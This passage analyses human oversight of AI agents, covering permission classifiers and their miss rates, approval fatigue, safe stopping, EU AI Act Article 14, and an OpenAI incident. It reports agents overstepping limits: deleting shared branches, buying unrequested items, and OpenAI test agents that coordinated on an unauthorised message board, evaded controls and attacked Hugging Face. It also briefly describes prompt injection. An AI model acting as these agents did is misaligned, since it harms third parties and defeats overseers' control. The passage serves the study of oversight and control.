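Permissions cannot specify what the user wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent prepared to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The agent had the necessary access, so a list of permitted tools would not have stopped it.

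Anthropic sorts an agent's calls into three tiers. The agent can read and search files freely. It can edit files inside the project, where version control keeps the old text. For most other calls, a second model, the classifier, compares the action with what the user asked for and blocks it if it looks dangerous and the user has not authorised it. The classifier resembles the monitor in run-time assurance, except that nobody has verified it.

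When Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as having the user's consent.

### Stopping an agent without leaving a mess

Pausing stops the agent before its next call and keeps its work. Cancelling ends the task. Revoking the agent's credentials, the passwords and keys it uses, cuts off its access to other systems even if its own software has stopped responding to commands. This meets the requirement that an override not depend on the part that has failed. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that designers have to build such controls deliberately, including a way for the user to take over the task.

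Stopping an agent abruptly can itself cause damage. Suppose the checkout agent has to rename a function in 40 files, and someone cancels the task after 20. Half the files still use the old name, so the checkout breaks. If the agent instead edits a copy, and the copy replaces the original in a single final step, stopping the agent any time before that step leaves the old version running.

Some steps, such as refunding a customer and then sending an email about it, cannot be held back for a single swap. The designer has to plan in advance how to reverse or correct each of these steps, and give that job to a separate program with its own credentials so that revoking the agent's access does not also prevent the repair. Deciding when to cut access resembles choosing between emergency-stop categories 0 and 1. If the agent is only making mistakes, it is better to finish or undo the current step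 before cutting access. If it is attacking something, the operator should cut access first and repair the damage later.

The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers a request for help. Claude Code stops and asks the user after the classifier has blocked three calls in a row or 20 in a session. If it is running with no user to ask, the process ends. This is a simple minimal risk manoeuvre, although it does not undo what the agent has already done.

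### Reviewing 20 calls a minute

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls a minute and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to judge each one. If the agent keeps working during a review, it makes ten more calls before the reviewer finishes. If one of those calls deletes a database, the reviewer's answer comes too late to prevent it.

A human may have too little time to intervene in either a car at 130 km/h or an AI agent, but the agent can usually wait. Requiring approval before a tool call gives the reviewer as much time as they need, so the designer has to choose which calls are worth the delay.

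An agent makes 1,200 calls in an hour of work, and one reviewer would need ten hours to check every call. Hiring more reviewers would do little to speed up a single agent, because each call usually depends on the result of the previous one.

A filter could send the reviewer only irreversible calls. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8% of the calls made through its public API appeared to be irreversible. At that rate the reviewer would get about ten requests an hour from each agent and spend five minutes on them. One person could in theory serve 12 agents, although requests that arrived together would have to queue. The time saved depends on the share staying low. If it rose to 10%, an hour of agent work would need an hour of review. If the filter mistook one irreversible call in ten for a reversible one, each agent would make about one irreversible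 call an hour without review.

If a person reviews the work afterwards, the agent loses no time, and the reviewer can judge the finished change as a whole instead of 1,200 fragments. But the review comes too late to stop an irreversible call. A ten-minute task has 200 calls, and if 0.8% of calls are irreversible and fall at random, there is an 80% chance that the task includes at least one. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster towards the end, when the agent publishes or sends its work, so a designer can place the review just before that point.

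Reviewing an action may take less than thirty seconds. In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve every action took about eight seconds for each. At that speed, reviewing an hour of agent work would still take 2 hours 40 minutes.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of them, and that the share had passed 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among new users to about 9% among experienced users (a turn is one stretch of work between the user's messages).

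Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. The figures fit that interpretation, but also others. A user who approves each step can reject a bad one without interrupting, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or corrections. These data don't measure how often people stepped in before an irreversible mistake.

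Anthropic has also measured how carefully people read approval requests. Claude Code users approve 97% of them, but this is weak evidence of inattention because most requests are harmless. For a more informative controlled experiment, Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests.

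The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Human review added almost nothing to the check in this experiment, but the testers were working on someone else's code and had nothing at stake. Anthropic also sells the product and was justifying a decision to make the check the default. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that the check is better than constant approval requests but points out that it still misses 11%.

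Independent studies support the finding that people approve many requests without looking closely, though the evidence is mostly self-reported. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. They were firmer about some limits, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

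Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully checked the agent's code. Code review cannot make up for careless approval, because a command that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Only 20% said they logged or audited what their agents did.

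Yan ran an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of these. That is far better than 13.6%, perhaps partly because the approval requests described the consequences in plain language, but the tasks behind the two figures were so different that the comparison is only suggestive.

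A third group in the experiment first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. These rules were the closest anyone came to writing an envelope, but the group did worse, blocking about 40% of unwanted actions. The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions when the requests arrived. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, which weakens the comparison. Still, a rule that refers every case to a tired or hurried person barely limits the agent.

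The content of an approval request also matters. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files, so even a careful user could not have judged it. Reports of damage cannot show how often approval works, but they do show that a request should state the command's effect, such as "deletes 212 files", as well as the command itself.

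*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses modelling to argue that asking about more actions can even make an agent less safe, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures allow a rough check. Suppose a filter sends the reviewer 90% of the dangerous calls and little else, so that the reviewer stays fresh and catches 17% of the dangerous calls they see. The filter and reviewer together then stop about 15% of all dangerous calls. A reviewer who sees every call, and whose catch rate has fallen to 5%, stops a third as many. Both results are poor, which is a reason to block the worst actions automatically.

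Reviewing an agent's work afterwards can also fail, because people may miss defects and still feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people short programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a hidden defect. The code passed the visible checks, and the participants knew those checks covered only the basics. They failed to fix the defect in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. When a failed check exposed the defect, they identified it readily.

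The participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The extra time may have helped them find the defect, or they may have taken longer because finding it gave them more to do. Better automatic tests seem more likely to help, because they turn hidden defects into visible ones.

### OpenAI's July 2026 incident

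In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) acknowledges that the agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems. The timeline shows that the people in charge were late to understand what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
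| May | OpenAI staff detect unauthorised activity by agents and block it |
| May and June | Similar activity continues |
| Early July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and staff rebuild the affected system |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI identifies its own agents as the likely source |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports |

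OpenAI identified the source a week after the attack had ended. Its staff could have shut the agents down at any time, but they did not know they needed to. In the time budget, detection alone took about nine days from the start of the attack, which lasted about three days.

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* adds that the leaders who dealt with the outage in early July did not know how the agents had been communicating or why it mattered, and treated the outage as a technical fault. Whoever handles the next incident therefore needs reports of unusual agent behaviour and the authority to stop the agents.

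TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI plans to escalate alerts faster and to pause some activity when staff cannot resolve an alert quickly. Pausing makes stopping the default when nobody has an answer, as Regulation 157 does when a driver fails to respond. If alerts are often false, it will often stop work unnecessarily. Uber faced a similar problem before the Tempe crash and chose to delay its car's braking, so the rule needs protection from people under pressure to keep the work moving.

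### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a general legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. A coding agent is not high-risk merely because it is an agent, but one that ranks job applicants generally would be. The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

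- understand its capabilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit. For AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover, they start on 2 August 2028.

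The article lets the designer decide how often a person must approve an action, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company would benefit from looser rules, but the independent evidence on approval supports the same conclusion.

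Awareness of over-reliance is the weakest item on the list. In a study by Wu and colleagues, knowing about the risk evidently did not make developers careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavier users may simply hear about more problems, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A provider could test reviewers by inserting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and measuring how many they refuse.

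Meeting the requirement for a safe state takes more than adding a stop button, because an agent's provider also has to know which changes will be half-finished at any moment and how to complete or reverse them.

### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

The comparison between driving automation and AI agents is strongest for the human overseer. Drivers and reviewers both become complacent about a machine that is usually right, and both need time to understand a situation the machine has created. The comparison also applies to enforcement, because a limit works better when the person or model it restrains cannot ignore it.

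These methods fail to define an AI agent's operating envelope. Engineers can calculate an automated car's maximum safe speed from its detection range, but nobody has an equivalent formula for an open-ended task such as fixing an online store's checkout. Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but they do not identify the tasks it does well, so an agent can stay within every limit in the table and still write code that charges customers twice.

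An agent may also encounter content designed to mislead it, whereas roadworks confuse a car's camera only by accident. In a technique called prompt injection, a web page contains hidden instructions meant to turn an agent against its user. In tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models with the automatic check on. However, the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and real attackers can keep changing their methods. Unlike a car with a speed limiter, OpenAI's agents got round controls without any attacker involved.

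Supervision is harder still when there are many agents. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes oversight of many agents as a problem of allocating scarce attention, because one person cannot review every decision. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in OpenAI's incident, and about 700 joined the attack. If 1,200 agents each worked at the rate in the earlier example, reviewing only their irreversible calls would occupy 96 people full time. Agents can also influence one another. Engadget reports that some of OpenAI's agents objected to certain tasks on ethical grounds, but others continued the attack. If other agents can take over a stopped agent's work, the operator needs a control that stops the whole group.

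An agent's effects may also continue after it is stopped. Its emails remain in people's inboxes, and any jobs it has scheduled will still run. If the checkout agent publishes a wrong price at noon and someone stops it a minute later, the shop keeps selling at that price until a person restores the old one.
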